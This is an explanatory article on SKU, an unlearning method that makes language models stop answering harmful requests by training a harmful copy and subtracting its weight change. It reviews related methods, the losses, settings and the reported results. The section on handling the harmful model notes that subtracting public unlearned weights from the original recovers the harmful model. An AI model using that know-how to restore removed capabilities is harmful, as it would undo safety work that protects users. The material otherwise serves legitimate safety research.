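# Selective Knowledge negation Unlearning (SKU): removing harmful responses from a language model by learning them and then subtracting them

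## The problem SKU addresses and the two methods it builds on

Selective Knowledge negation Unlearning (SKU) makes a large language model stop answering harmful requests while still answering ordinary ones. Liu, Dou and three colleagues at the University of Notre Dame and the University of Pennsylvania introduced it in *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* (Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, 2024). SKU first trains a copy of the model to give harmful answers. It then subtracts the resulting change in the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) from the original model. Liu and colleagues claim that this cuts harmful answers to a few per cent, close to the rate of the most aggressive earlier method, without that method's damage to harmless answers.

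Language models learn from enormous amounts of web text, some of it abusive or dangerous, and without further training they often give harmful answers to harmful questions. The usual remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people write and compare answers and the model is trained to produce the kind they prefer. This takes a lot of human labour and computation. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023) proposed a less demanding method for developers whose first concern is to stop harmful answers. They collect only examples of what the model should not write, and train it away from them. Such examples are easy to get from user reports or from testers who deliberately provoke the model. In the paper's experiments, this training took about 2% of the computing time of RLHF. SKU belongs to this line of work.

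### Unlearning a behaviour

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data or behaviour. The idea began with removing data, as when a person asks a company to delete records it has already used to train a model. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) state the classical goal, which is to divide the training data into a part to forget and a part to keep, and make the model behave like one trained only on the part to keep.

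The obvious way to get such a model is to train it from scratch on the cleaned data. But this means paying for the whole training run again, which is often prohibitively expensive for a large model, and developers who start from somebody else's model may not even have the training data. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) explain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a training example can't be deleted from a model the way a record can be deleted from a database. A database stores each record in its own place, but nobody can identify which weights hold a given training example.

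Harmful behaviour poses a further difficulty, because nobody could list the documents to leave out. Harmful material is scattered through the web text, and models generalise, so a model can produce a dangerous answer that appears in none of its training documents.

SKU works instead with two small collections of examples. The forget set holds harmful prompts, each with a harmful response. The normal set holds harmless prompts and responses, on which the model should keep working. Neither set has to come from the model's training data. Liu and colleagues take this arrangement from Yao and colleagues, who treat the harmful pairs as samples of a general behaviour. The method is therefore of little use unless its effect carries over to harmful prompts outside the forget set.

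"Unlearning" here means removing a behaviour. There is no retrained model to compare with, and the test is what the model writes. A survey by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, separates methods that aim to remove knowledge from a model from methods that only suppress it in the output, and suggests that suppression may be enough for filtering harmful knowledge. It counts weight subtraction as a removal method, but this describes the method's aim. A low rate of harmful answers is evidence only about behaviour on the prompts tested, and the underlying information may still be in the weights.

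### Gradient ascent and why it does not settle

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the prompt and the response so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training looks at the token that actually comes next and computes a loss: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. This is the next-token cross-entropy loss. For a prompt x and a response y it adds up over the tokens of the response:

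L(x, y; θ) = − Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁; θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, a token with probability 0.01 adds 4.6, and a token with a probability of one in a million adds 13.8.

Ordinary training is gradient descent. The gradient, written ∇L, is the direction in which a change of weights raises the loss fastest, and each training step moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction. Gradient ascent flips the sign and runs on the forget set:

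θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + λ ∇L(x, y; θₜ)

The learning rate λ sets the size of each step, and each step makes the harmful response less probable. Yao and colleagues chose this approach because it needs no examples of good answers and takes about as much computation as fine-tuning, which means briefly training a finished model further on a small dataset. They also expected a large model to have enough spare capacity to tolerate it.

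The trouble comes from the logarithm in the loss. In gradient descent, the loss cannot fall below zero, and the gradient on the right token's score, which is proportional to 1 − p, shrinks to zero as the token's probability p approaches 1. Gradient ascent drives p towards 0, where the loss has no upper limit and 1 − p stays close to 1, so the gradient does not shrink. Zhang and colleagues work this out for a simple linear classifier, where the gradient remains roughly equal to the input even for an example the classifier has already forgotten. Each further step can then change the output by a constant amount, and the model's distance from its starting point can grow linearly with the number of steps.

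Gradient ascent changes the same weights that all the model's other abilities depend on. On TOFU, a benchmark built from biographies of fictional authors, Zhang and colleagues found that it quickly reduced general performance to zero. The quality of the forgetting improved briefly and then fell too, and the model ended up writing gibberish. They call this catastrophic collapse.

Stopping gradient ascent early is hard to time because the loss is a poor guide. Yao and colleagues ran gradient ascent on OPT-1.3B, a small open model. After about 200 batches, the loss on harmful examples had climbed above 60, but the model still gave harmful answers. After about 1,000 batches, it answered the harmful prompts with whitespace or nonsense, and it also answered harmless trivia questions with nonsense.

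Later work on image classifiers found much the same. In *Ascent Fails to Forget*, Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) tried many learning rates and durations, and most runs either hardly changed the model or broke it. They also analyse logistic regression, a basic two-class classifier, when the data to forget resemble the data to keep. Combining ascent on the data to forget with descent on the data to keep can then move the model away from the retrained model, so that doing nothing would have been better. This theoretical result judges unlearning by comparison with a retrained model, which does not exist for SKU's task, but sensitivity to settings is a problem with or without that comparison.

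One fix is to keep gradient ascent but limit its effect. Yao and colleagues added other terms to the loss to counterbalance it. Zhang and colleagues later proposed negative preference optimization, which changes the loss so that an example counts for less and less once the model has forgotten it.

### GA+Mismatch

Their method, which later papers call GA+Mismatch, combines gradient ascent with two other kinds of training. Every step lowers three losses at once:

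θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ε₁ ∇L_fgt − ε₂ ∇L_rdn − ε₃ ∇L_nor

The numbers ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ set the weight of each loss.

- **L_fgt** is minus the cross-entropy loss on the harmful responses. Lowering it is the same thing as gradient ascent.
- **L_rdn** is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on harmful prompts paired with random, unrelated responses from the normal set. It trains the model to put something harmless, and at least grammatical, where the harmful answer was.
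- **L_nor** is the KL divergence between the original model's next-token probabilities and the current model's, on normal prompts. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another and is zero when they are equal, so this term penalises drift.

Much of the design came from trial and error. Yao and colleagues found that the KL term preserved ordinary answers better than plain cross-entropy training on normal examples. They compute the forgetting loss only on the response, not the prompt. They also found that the normal set should have the same format as the forget set. If one set is questions and answers and the other is book text, the model can learn to react to the format instead of unlearning the harmful content.

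The forget term can still decrease without limit, and the other two terms only counteract it. On the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, GA+Mismatch cut the harmful rate (the share of answers to harmful prompts that a judge model labels harmful) from 54% to 1%, but more than 80% of the text the model then produced for those prompts was a single repeated character. With only bad examples to train on, Yao and colleagues count nonsense as a success. For normal prompts, they report answers of about the original quality, as scored by a model trained to rate answers, although the Llama 2 answers resembled the original ones much less than before. Liu and colleagues later tested the same method differently and found severe damage to normal answers, which SKU is meant to avoid. SKU keeps the three-part loss but reverses it, so that training deliberately makes the model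 worse and a subtraction does the forgetting.

### Task vectors and negation

The subtraction comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They start from a pre-trained model with weights θ_pre and fine-tune it on some task, which gives weights θ_ft. The task vector is the difference, weight by weight:

τ = θ_ft − θ_pre

Adding τ to the original weights simply gives back the fine-tuned model. Negation subtracts it:

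θ_new = θ_pre − λτ

The scaling factor λ (not the learning rate above) sets how much to subtract, and Ilharco and colleagues choose it by testing on held-out data. Suppose fine-tuning moves one weight from 0.50 to 0.53. With λ = 1, negation subtracts that change of 0.03 from the original weight, giving 0.47. The hope is that if fine-tuning made the model better at the task, an equal change in the opposite direction will make it worse at that task without affecting its other abilities. Nothing guarantees this in a network with many layers, so the first evidence for it came from experiments.

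The main experiment used CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned each model on eight image-classification tasks, among them traffic signs, handwritten digits and satellite photographs, and then subtracted each task vector in turn. As a control they measured accuracy on ImageNet, a large general collection of images. The results for ViT-L/14, the largest of the three models, were:

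| Version of ViT-L/14 | Average accuracy on the tasks to forget | Accuracy on the control task |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.8% | 75.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 3.93% | 16.3% |
| Random vector | 60.9% | 72.9% |
| Negated task vector | 19.0% | 72.9% |

Negation lowered accuracy by 45.8 percentage points on the target tasks and by 2.6 on the control task, ImageNet. Gradient ascent lowered target accuracy further, but it also destroyed performance on the control task. A random vector with the same size as the task vector in every layer lowered control accuracy by the same 2.6 points but barely affected the target tasks. So the forgetting came from the task vector's direction, while the small loss on ImageNet seems to be what any change of that size would cause.

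A second experiment comes closer to SKU's purpose. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model from OpenAI, on highly toxic online comments. The fine-tuned model wrote toxic text 57% of the time. They then subtracted the task vector from the original model and used an automatic classifier to check a thousand outputs. The toxic share fell from 4.8% in the original model to 0.8%. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9 on a set of Wikipedia articles. Gradient ascent removed all the toxic outputs but pushed perplexity above ten billion. Fine-tuning on polite comments instead left 1.8% of outputs toxic, with a perplexity of 17.2.

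This is where SKU gets its central idea, which is to teach the model the bad behaviour, see how its weights change, and move the original weights in the opposite direction. The evidence was modest, because GPT-2 Large rarely wrote toxic text to begin with and the test did not measure whether a model would refuse, or fail, to answer a direct harmful question.

### When subtraction works

The theory came afterwards. Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, compare gradient ascent with the task-vector method on logistic regression, where they can prove what happens. Fine-tuning for a task vector is ordinary gradient descent on a loss f that cannot fall below zero. With a learning rate η, each step lowers the loss by at least

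η (1 − Lη/2) ‖∇f‖²

where L is a constant that limits how quickly the gradient can change. This amount is positive as long as η lies between 0 and 2/L and the gradient is not zero. The loss therefore keeps falling, and it converges to its optimal value.

Gradient ascent, by contrast, does not converge if the training examples overlap little with one another. The size of the gradient then never drops below a fixed positive number √C, so after t steps with learning rate η, the quantity that ascent minimises has fallen by at least tηC, and it keeps falling towards minus infinity.

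Wuerkaixi and colleagues conclude that task vectors are less prone to forgetting too much. The proof supports this only in part, because it concerns a very simple model and covers the fine-tuning that produces the vector but not the subtraction that follows. Subtraction happens once, so it cannot diverge as gradient ascent does, but a badly chosen λ can still do harm. SKU also adds terms to the fine-tuning loss that the theorem does not include.

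Whether subtraction removes the right thing depends on how the unwanted task relates to the wanted ones. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, study this for a one-layer transformer, a small version of the network design behind language models. They prove that negation can remove a task that is unrelated to the task to be kept, or one that conflicts with it. They also ran a small experiment in which a network had to tell odd digits from even ones, with colours that could serve as clues. When the two versions of the task were unrelated, subtraction reduced accuracy on the unwanted one to 50%, the same as guessing, while accuracy on the other stayed at 95%. When both versions relied on the same colour clue, no amount of subtraction usefully separated them, and the best setting was to subtract nothing.

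Harmful answers probably fall somewhere between these cases. A model fine-tuned on harmful questions and answers learns harmful content, but it also gets practice in answering questions, and subtraction may remove some of both. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) adjusts the subtraction separately for each weight to balance forgetting against retention. SKU instead changes how the harmful model is trained. Liu and colleagues found that plain negation left many harmful answers in place, and they designed SKU's extra loss terms to produce a better vector to subtract.

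## How to carry out SKU: train a harmful model, then subtract it

SKU starts from an original model θ_o, a forget set and a normal set. Stage one trains a copy of θ_o into a harmful model, θ_bad. Stage two subtracts the resulting weight change from θ_o to get the unlearned model, θ_u. Plain task-vector negation has the same two stages but trains the copy only on harmful questions and answers. SKU adds two more losses to this training.

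Liu and colleagues take their forget set only from the harmful pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of questions with answers labelled safe or unsafe. Their normal set is TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions. ByteDance's *LLM Unlearning* (2023), the code that Yao and colleagues released for GA+Mismatch, uses the same two datasets and puts every example into a single question-and-answer template.

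### Stage one: three losses

The guided distortion loss teaches the copy to answer harmful questions. It is the ordinary next-token cross-entropy loss, summed over the forget set:

L_GD = Σ L(x, y; θ), over all pairs (x, y) in the forget set

Training lowers this loss, so each step makes the harmful answers more probable. GA+Mismatch uses the same loss with the opposite sign, so its forget term can decrease without bound, while SKU's can converge.

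The random disassociation loss teaches the copy to answer harmful questions with harmful text that belongs to other questions. For each harmful prompt xᵢ, the method draws a set Yᵢ of k harmful responses at random, leaving out the prompt's own response:

L_RD = Σᵢ (1/k) Σ L(xᵢ, y; θ), where the inner sum runs over all y in Yᵢ

So a question about robbing a bank may come with instructions for hurting people. Dividing by k turns the inner sum into an average, so drawing more responses does not give the loss more weight. Liu and colleagues do not state their value of k, but ByteDance's script draws five responses.

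GA+Mismatch also has a random-answer loss, but its random answers are harmless because the trained model is the final product. In SKU, the random answers have to be harmful because the subtraction will reverse whatever the copy learns. Liu and colleagues argue that harmful content takes many forms, and that an unlearned model should not simply swap one harmful answer for another. The mismatched pairs are meant to give the copy more varied harmful material. Since a mismatched answer is unrelated to its question, the pairs may also mainly teach the copy to answer harmful questions with harmful text of some kind. Subtraction would then weaken that general habit along with the particular answers. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the random-answer loss did far more to lower the harmful rate than the preservation term did.

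The preservation divergence loss concerns normal prompts. At each position in a normal response, it compares the next-token probabilities of the original model, P, with those of the copy, Q. The usual definition of the KL divergence between them is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) log (P(v) / Q(v)), over all tokens v in the vocabulary

Suppose only two tokens are possible. If the original model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the copy gives each of them 0.5, the divergence is 0.37. Liu and colleagues negate the divergence and add it up over the normal set to get L_PD.

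Each training step then combines the three losses:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ε₁ ∇L_GD − ε₂ ∇L_RD + ε₃ ∇L_PD

The step changes the model's weights to lower the guided distortion and random disassociation losses and raise L_PD. As in GA+Mismatch, ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ weight the losses. The formula leaves out the learning rate, which scales the whole step.

### Settings

Liu and colleagues applied SKU to three models with these settings:

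| Model | Steps | Batch size | ε₁ | ε₂ | ε₃ | Learning rate | LoRA | A100 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | 1,000 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | no | 3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,000 | 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | yes | 4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,000 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | yes | 4 |

The number of training steps and the learning rate largely determine how far the copy's weights move from θ_o, and therefore how much stage two subtracts. Training for too few steps leaves harmful answers in place. Normal answers may be damaged if the training runs too long or the learning rate is too high. Liu and colleagues use a learning rate for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 that is a tenth of the rate for the other two models. They do not explain the choice, but it suggests that a new model would need some tuning.

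The batch size is the number of examples in each step. With 1,000 steps and two harmful pairs per step, the copy trains on at most 2,000 harmful pairs, or 1,000 for the 13-billion-parameter model.

The loss weights influence which direction the copy moves. Matching and mismatched harmful answers have equal weight for OPT-2.7B, while for the Llama 2 models the matching answers have two and a half times the weight of the mismatched ones. The preservation term has the smallest weight for all of these models.

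LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a large model without changing all its weights. Most of a model's weights are in large matrices. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The model then uses W + BA. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 32, B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, and together they hold about 262,000 weights, or 1.6% as many, so training needs much less memory. Liu and colleagues do not state their rank. ByteDance's script uses 32 and adapts only two of the matrices in each layer.

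With LoRA, the task vector for a matrix is BA, and it is zero for every matrix that LoRA does not adapt. The survey *Machine Unlearning in Generative AI* (2024) negates the task vector by keeping A and replacing B with −B. Only one of the two may change sign, because (−B)(−A) equals BA.

The A100 is a data-centre graphics processor, here with 80 GB of memory. A second model takes up part of that memory because the preservation term is calculated from the predictions of both the original and the copy. The subtraction also uses both models, but a program can do it one matrix at a time.

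### Stage two: the subtraction

The second stage takes two lines:

τ_bad = θ_bad − θ_o

θ_u = θ_o − τ_bad

Substituting the first equation into the second gives θ_u = 2θ_o − θ_bad, so the original model lies halfway between the harmful model and the unlearned one. This stage needs no data or training.

The subtraction modifies every weight that stage one changed, whatever the reason for the change, so any selectivity has to come from stage one. Liu and colleagues write that the subtraction modifies only the parts of the model that harmful knowledge has influenced, but this is strictly true only if stage one changed nothing else.

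SKU subtracts the whole vector, which means a scaling factor of 1. Ilharco and colleagues instead chose the factor using held-out data, and some evidence suggests this is worthwhile. In *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) subtracted task vectors from models that control a robot arm. When they removed the skill of opening a drawer, factors of 0.75 and 1 both cut success at that task to zero, but average success on three other skills was about 75% with the smaller factor and 38% with the larger. Removing another skill took a factor of 1.25, and at 1.5 the robot failed at everything. These numbers do not carry over to SKU, because controlling a robot is very different from answering questions. But once τ_bad exists, trying several factors takes little compute, because each trial requires only another subtraction and another test. Changing the length of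 training cannot fully replace this, since it can change the vector's direction as well as its size.

### Handling the harmful model

Stage one produces a model that answers dangerous questions more readily than the original. A developer has to store it securely, restrict who can run it, and delete it once the subtraction has worked. The same precautions apply to any checkpoints and to τ_bad, because anyone who has the original model can add τ_bad to it to recover θ_bad. If the model was trained with LoRA, τ_bad is a small file that is easy to copy.

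Deleting the harmful model does not prevent others from recovering it if the original and unlearned weights are both public. Rearranging the subtraction gives θ_bad = 2θ_o − θ_u, so anyone can compute the harmful weights from the two public models, apart from rounding errors. The original weights of both OPT and Llama 2 can be downloaded. SKU is therefore safer for a developer who offers the unlearned model only as a service than for one who publishes its weights.

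### Which way the preservation term pushes

According to Liu and colleagues, the preservation term keeps the final model useful because stage one maximises the difference between the copy and the original on normal prompts, and the subtraction then reverses this difference. Both their equations and their reasoning raise problems.

The equations do the opposite of what the explanation describes. L_PD equals −D, and the update changes the weights to raise L_PD, which lowers D. In the two-token example, L_PD is −0.37, and raising it towards zero brings the copy's probabilities back towards 0.9 and 0.1. If the equations are followed as written, training therefore keeps the models close on normal prompts. The version in the ACL proceedings has the same signs, and Liu and colleagues label the term "Negative KL Loss" in their diagram of the method. They may have counted the minus sign twice when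 writing the equations, or the equations may be right and the explanation wrong.

A short calculation favours keeping the models close. It is original here, not taken from Liu and colleagues, and it holds only for small changes in the weights. Let D(τ) be the KL divergence on normal prompts between the original model and a model with weights θ_o + τ. At τ = 0 the two models are identical, so D is zero. Since a KL divergence is never negative, this is its lowest point, and its slope there is zero too. The first term that remains is the curvature:

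D(τ) ≈ ½ τᵀFτ

F is the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how strongly the model's output probabilities react to small changes in each weight and each pair of weights. For the subtracted model, τ becomes −τ, and the two minus signs cancel:

½ (−τ)ᵀF(−τ) = ½ τᵀFτ

The unlearned model is therefore about as far from the original on normal prompts as the harmful model was, so pushing the harmful model away from the original before the subtraction also leaves the unlearned model far from it.

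SKU subtracts τ_bad from θ_o, which moves the weights from the original model in the direction opposite to the harmful training. The explanation would be right if SKU subtracted τ_bad from θ_bad instead, which would simply undo that training. Moving the opposite way works on harmful prompts because the loss on harmful answers has a slope at θ_o, so if a small move one way makes those answers more probable, the opposite move makes them less probable. The KL divergence has zero slope at θ_o, and a small move either way increases it.

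An example with two weights makes this concrete. Let w₁ serve normal prompts and w₂ harmful ones, with θ_o = (1, 1).

| | θ_bad | τ_bad | θ_u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models kept close on normal prompts | (1.1, 1.6) | (0.1, 0.6) | (0.9, 0.4) |
| Models driven apart on normal prompts | (1.5, 1.6) | (0.5, 0.6) | (0.5, 0.4) |

In both cases w₂ falls from 1 to 0.4, so the forgetting is the same. But w₁ ends at 0.9 if training held it near its original value and at 0.5 if training pushed it away. If the Fisher information is 1 for w₁ and 0 for w₂, the divergence on normal prompts is ½ × 0.1² = 0.005 in the first case and ½ × 0.5² = 0.125 in the second, 25 times as much.

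For larger changes, further terms matter, and some of them change sign with τ. The unlearned model could then be closer to the original than the harmful model was, or further away. Liu and colleagues' argument doesn't show that it would be closer. Driving the models apart also has the drawback of gradient ascent, because the KL divergence has no upper limit and training could keep increasing it indefinitely. With the signs as printed, training can't push any part of the objective to infinity.

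Liu and colleagues' released training script would show which version they ran. There are some hints that it was the one that keeps the models close. ByteDance's script for GA+Mismatch does this by adding its KL term, with a positive weight, to a total that training minimises. The command for running SKU uses the same names for its three loss weights, so the SKU script may well be adapted from ByteDance's, though Liu and colleagues could have changed the sign. They also found that answers to normal prompts became somewhat worse without the term, as one would expect if it keeps the models close. Given the calculation above, a developer who wants a preservation term should minimise the usual KL divergence.

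### When subtraction is selective

A good τ_bad changes the model a lot on harmful prompts and very little on normal ones. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Editing with Task Vector Bases*, prove a limit on the damage that negation can do to a task the developer wants to keep. If τ is the vector to subtract and α a scaling factor between 0 and 1, then

L_keep(θ_o − ατ) − L_keep(θ_o) ≤ hC(3/2 + s)

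The left side is the increase in loss on the task to keep. On the right, C is an upper limit on the squared length of the task vectors, and h measures how sharply the loss on the kept task curves near the weights that fine-tuning on that task would reach. The last term, s, is the largest absolute cosine between two task vectors. It is 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal) and 1 when they lie along the same line.

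The proof starts from the best weights for the kept task, which differ from θ_o by that task's vector, τ_keep. After subtraction, the model differs from those weights by τ_keep + ατ, whose squared length is at most 2C(1 + s). Given the curvature, the loss is then at most hC(1 + s) above its best value. The other ½hC allows for the gap between the original model and the best weights. If the two vectors point the same way, subtraction moves the model directly away from the best weights for the kept task. This could happen in SKU to the extent that harmful and harmless examples both train the model to answer questions.

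Near-orthogonality helps, but under the theorem it is not enough by itself. Going from s = 1 to s = 0 lowers the limit by 40%, from 2.5hC to 1.5hC. Halving the length of all the vectors cuts C, and therefore the limit, by 75%. Small weight changes and a flat loss therefore matter at least as much as the angle between the vectors. Zeng and colleagues measured two image models and found task vectors 0.33% to 0.65% as long as the vector of the model's own weights, so C can be small in practice. Nobody has published the corresponding figure for SKU.

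Small cosines are also common, since two random directions in a space of 7 billion weights typically have a cosine of about 0.00001. Wang and colleagues found that the average cosine between vectors did not explain their results. When they subtracted the full vector for each of ten robot skills in turn, five subtractions suppressed the intended skill while preserving a fair part of the others, three failed to suppress it, and two ruined every skill.

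The quantity ½τᵀFτ is more informative than the cosine because it accounts for how sensitive the model's outputs on normal prompts are to changes in the weights along τ. A short vector in a sensitive direction can do more harm than a long one in an insensitive direction. The quantity also implies that, for small changes, the KL divergence between θ_bad and θ_o on normal prompts should be close to the divergence that the subtraction will cause. A developer can therefore measure it with little compute during stage one and stop if it grows too large. This check depends on the prompts used. TruthfulQA consists of short factual questions, so a low divergence on those is weak evidence of how the subtraction will affect writing code or holding a long conversation.

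## How the authors measured SKU against gradient ascent, and what they found

Liu and colleagues tested SKU on OPT-2.7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B. These are base models, without the training that teaches chat models to refuse requests, and each gave harmful answers to more than half of the harmful test prompts. For comparison, the researchers ran gradient ascent, GA+Mismatch and plain task-vector negation on the same models. They also tried ordinary fine-tuning on the answers that PKU-SafeRLHF labels safe, hoping this would make the models' answers less harmful.

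Each resulting model answered 100 harmful prompts from the forget set, 100 harmful prompts not used in training, and 100 normal prompts. Liu and colleagues do not describe a similar split for the normal prompts, so the preservation term may have used some of the utility test questions during training.

### Which answers counted as harmful

GPT-4, a model from OpenAI, judged the answers to harmful prompts. Its instructions included 21 sample answers with explanations, three for each of seven categories. Liu and colleagues illustrate the categories with a question about how to ruin a neighbour's lawn:

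| Answer | Label |
|---|---|
| Instructions for ruining the lawn | Harmful |
| Instructions for some other harmful act, such as robbing a bank | Harmful |
| Random text with violent or abusive words | Harmful |
| Nothing but whitespace | Harmless |
| Random text without such words | Harmless |
| An irrelevant remark, such as that the sky is blue | Harmless |
| A refusal that gives a reason | Harmless |

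This rule is strict in that an answer can count as harmful even if it doesn't help with the question. That makes sense for SKU, because its first stage trains the copy on harmful answers to the wrong questions.

In another respect the rule is lenient, because a model that writes nothing gets a perfect score of 0%. This helps gradient ascent. Its answers to harmful prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, which indicates that most were meaningless, so its harmful rate of 1% or 2% is low partly because the model can no longer write coherently.

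Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The gains do not make up for the losses*, object to this way of counting. They argue that blank and irrelevant answers annoy users and are irresponsible in an assistant that aims to be honest, and they accept only a clear refusal as a good answer. Yao and colleagues had accepted nonsense because their method has only bad examples to learn from. This looser standard is reasonable for testing whether the model still produces harmful text, but it is a poor guide to whether people would want to use the model.

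SKU's answers to harmful prompts, with perplexities between 20 and 27, were much more readable than gradient ascent's. But Liu and colleagues do not report how many were refusals and how many were fluent but irrelevant. SKU's training does not reward refusals, so irrelevant answers may have been common. Liu and colleagues also do not report checking GPT-4's labels against human judgement.

### How they measured normal answers

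For normal prompts, Liu and colleagues used two automatic scores, perplexity and BLEURT. The perplexity of a text with t tokens is

PPL = exp(−(1/t) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁))

The probabilities come from a separate GPT-2 model trained on Wikipedia articles, so perplexity measures how predictable the text is to that model. A perplexity of 20 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities GPT-2 gave the tokens is one in 20. Random strings of characters can have perplexities in the thousands.

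After long gradient ascent, one of Yao and colleagues' models answered a question about obesity in China by stating that the country has over 2,000 million people. A fluent sentence like this can have a low perplexity even though it is false. Repetitive text can have a low perplexity too, because it is easy to predict. Yao and colleagues therefore also measured the share of distinct tokens in each text, and they treated perplexity as meaningless when more than 80% of the text repeated a single character. Liu and colleagues do not report a measure of repetition.

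BLEURT compares each answer with the original model's answer. The documentation for Google Research's *BLEURT* describes it as a model trained on human ratings of how well one sentence conveys the meaning of another. In practice, its scores are noisy and also reflect fluency. The scale depends on the version, and on the one Google Research recommends, 0 means a random output and 1 a perfect one. Liu and colleagues don't name the version they used, but it was almost certainly a different one, because they report averages between −0.85 and −2.1 for the modified models. Their scores are therefore useful for comparing methods but have no clear meaning on their own.

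The scores also lack a natural reference point. The original models score about 0.85 against themselves, which suggests that Liu and colleagues compared each answer with an identical copy. But a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. When Yao and colleagues compared answers from the original Llama 2 7B with other answers from the same model, they got only −0.421, even though they kept the best match for each prompt. They got −0.825 for OPT-2.7B. Some of the distance between SKU and the original model may therefore be ordinary variation, which Liu and colleagues could have measured by scoring a second set of answers from the original model against the first.

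Neither score measures whether the model still knows things or can reason. Liu and colleagues ran no benchmark of knowledge, mathematics or reasoning, and they did not score the TruthfulQA answers for truth, which is what that dataset was built to test. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) argues for testing what a model can write in areas outside the forget set, so that researchers can distinguish the removal of particular knowledge from a general loss of ability. Zhao and colleagues also ask for tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. They say that earlier work measured utility only by perplexity. This overlooks BLEURT, though BLEURT cannot show that an answer is correct either.

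### Results

These are the results for Llama 2 7B:

| Method | Harmful rate, forget-set prompts | Harmful rate, unseen prompts | Perplexity, normal prompts | BLEURT, normal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57% | 55% | 19.84 | 0.850 |
| Fine-tuning | 52% | 51% | 15.78 | −0.852 |
| Task vector | 35% | 39% | 72.22 | −1.341 |
| Gradient ascent | 2% | 1% | over 1,000 | −2.115 |
| GA+Mismatch | 3.5% | 5% | over 1,000 | −1.995 |
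| SKU | 3% | 3.5% | 24.86 | −1.211 |

SKU reduced the harmful rate about as much as the two gradient-ascent methods did. Its perplexity on normal prompts was a quarter higher than the original model's, while theirs was more than 50 times the original's. With plain negation, over a third of the answers were still harmful. Fine-tuning on safe answers produced the most fluent text but barely changed the harmful rate.

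SKU shows the same pattern on the other two models, with harmful rates of 3% on forget-set prompts and 4% on unseen ones. Fine-tuning, however, worked much better on OPT-2.7B, cutting the harmful rate from 54% to 18.5%.

The similar rates on seen and unseen prompts are good evidence that SKU did more than suppress particular answers. But Liu and colleagues do not name a separate source for the unseen prompts, which probably resemble the forget set in style, so it is unclear how far the result generalizes.

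SKU has a worse perplexity than the pre-trained Llama 2 7B, at 24.86 against 19.84, although Liu and colleagues write that it is better. SKU is also worse on the 13-billion-parameter model, at 24.27 against 19.53. It is better only on OPT-2.7B, at 25.46 against 31.51. SKU made both Llama models somewhat less fluent, but far less so than gradient ascent did.

Liu and colleagues also do not explain how they got a harmful rate of 3.5%. That rate is impossible with 100 answers judged once, because each answer would count for a whole percentage point. Every harmful rate in the paper is a multiple of half a point, which would fit 200 judgements. They may have used 200 prompts of each kind, as Yao and colleagues did, or collected or judged two answers per prompt.

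The sample is small, whether it contains 100 or 200 answers. If 3% of 100 independent answers are harmful, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1% to 8%. With 200 answers, it runs from about 1% to 6%. The differences between gradient ascent (2%), SKU (3%) and GA+Mismatch (3.5%) could easily be due to chance, but the difference between SKU and the task vector (35%) is far too large for that.

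Liu and colleagues rank the five methods on unlearning and on utility, then average the two ranks. SKU comes second on both for every model and has the best average. Ranks are a poor summary because they ignore the size of the differences. On Llama 2 7B, gradient ascent produces gibberish and fine-tuning gives harmful answers half the time, yet both have an average rank of 3. On unlearning, SKU ranks one place above GA+Mismatch for a difference of half a percentage point, and only two places above the task vector for a difference of 32 points. The raw numbers are stronger evidence for SKU than its average rank, since no other method tested combines a low harmful rate with readable normal answers.

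### Longer training

Liu and colleagues also measured how the results changed during training. On Llama 2 7B, gradient ascent had reduced the harmful rate to 5% by step 200, the first point on the curve. SKU took longer, reducing the rate from 44% to 3% by step 1,000. GA+Mismatch reduced it from 47% to 3.5%, and plain negation from 54% to 35%. Fine-tuning hardly changed it, from 57% to 53% according to the text, or 52% according to the main table.

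Over the same period, SKU's perplexity on normal prompts rose only from 23.92 to 24.86, and its BLEURT score fell slightly, from −1.10 to −1.211. GA+Mismatch's BLEURT score fell from −1.324 to −1.995, and its perplexity passed 1,000. This is some of the best evidence that SKU is selective, because the later part of training removed most of the harmful answers with almost no further loss of fluency.

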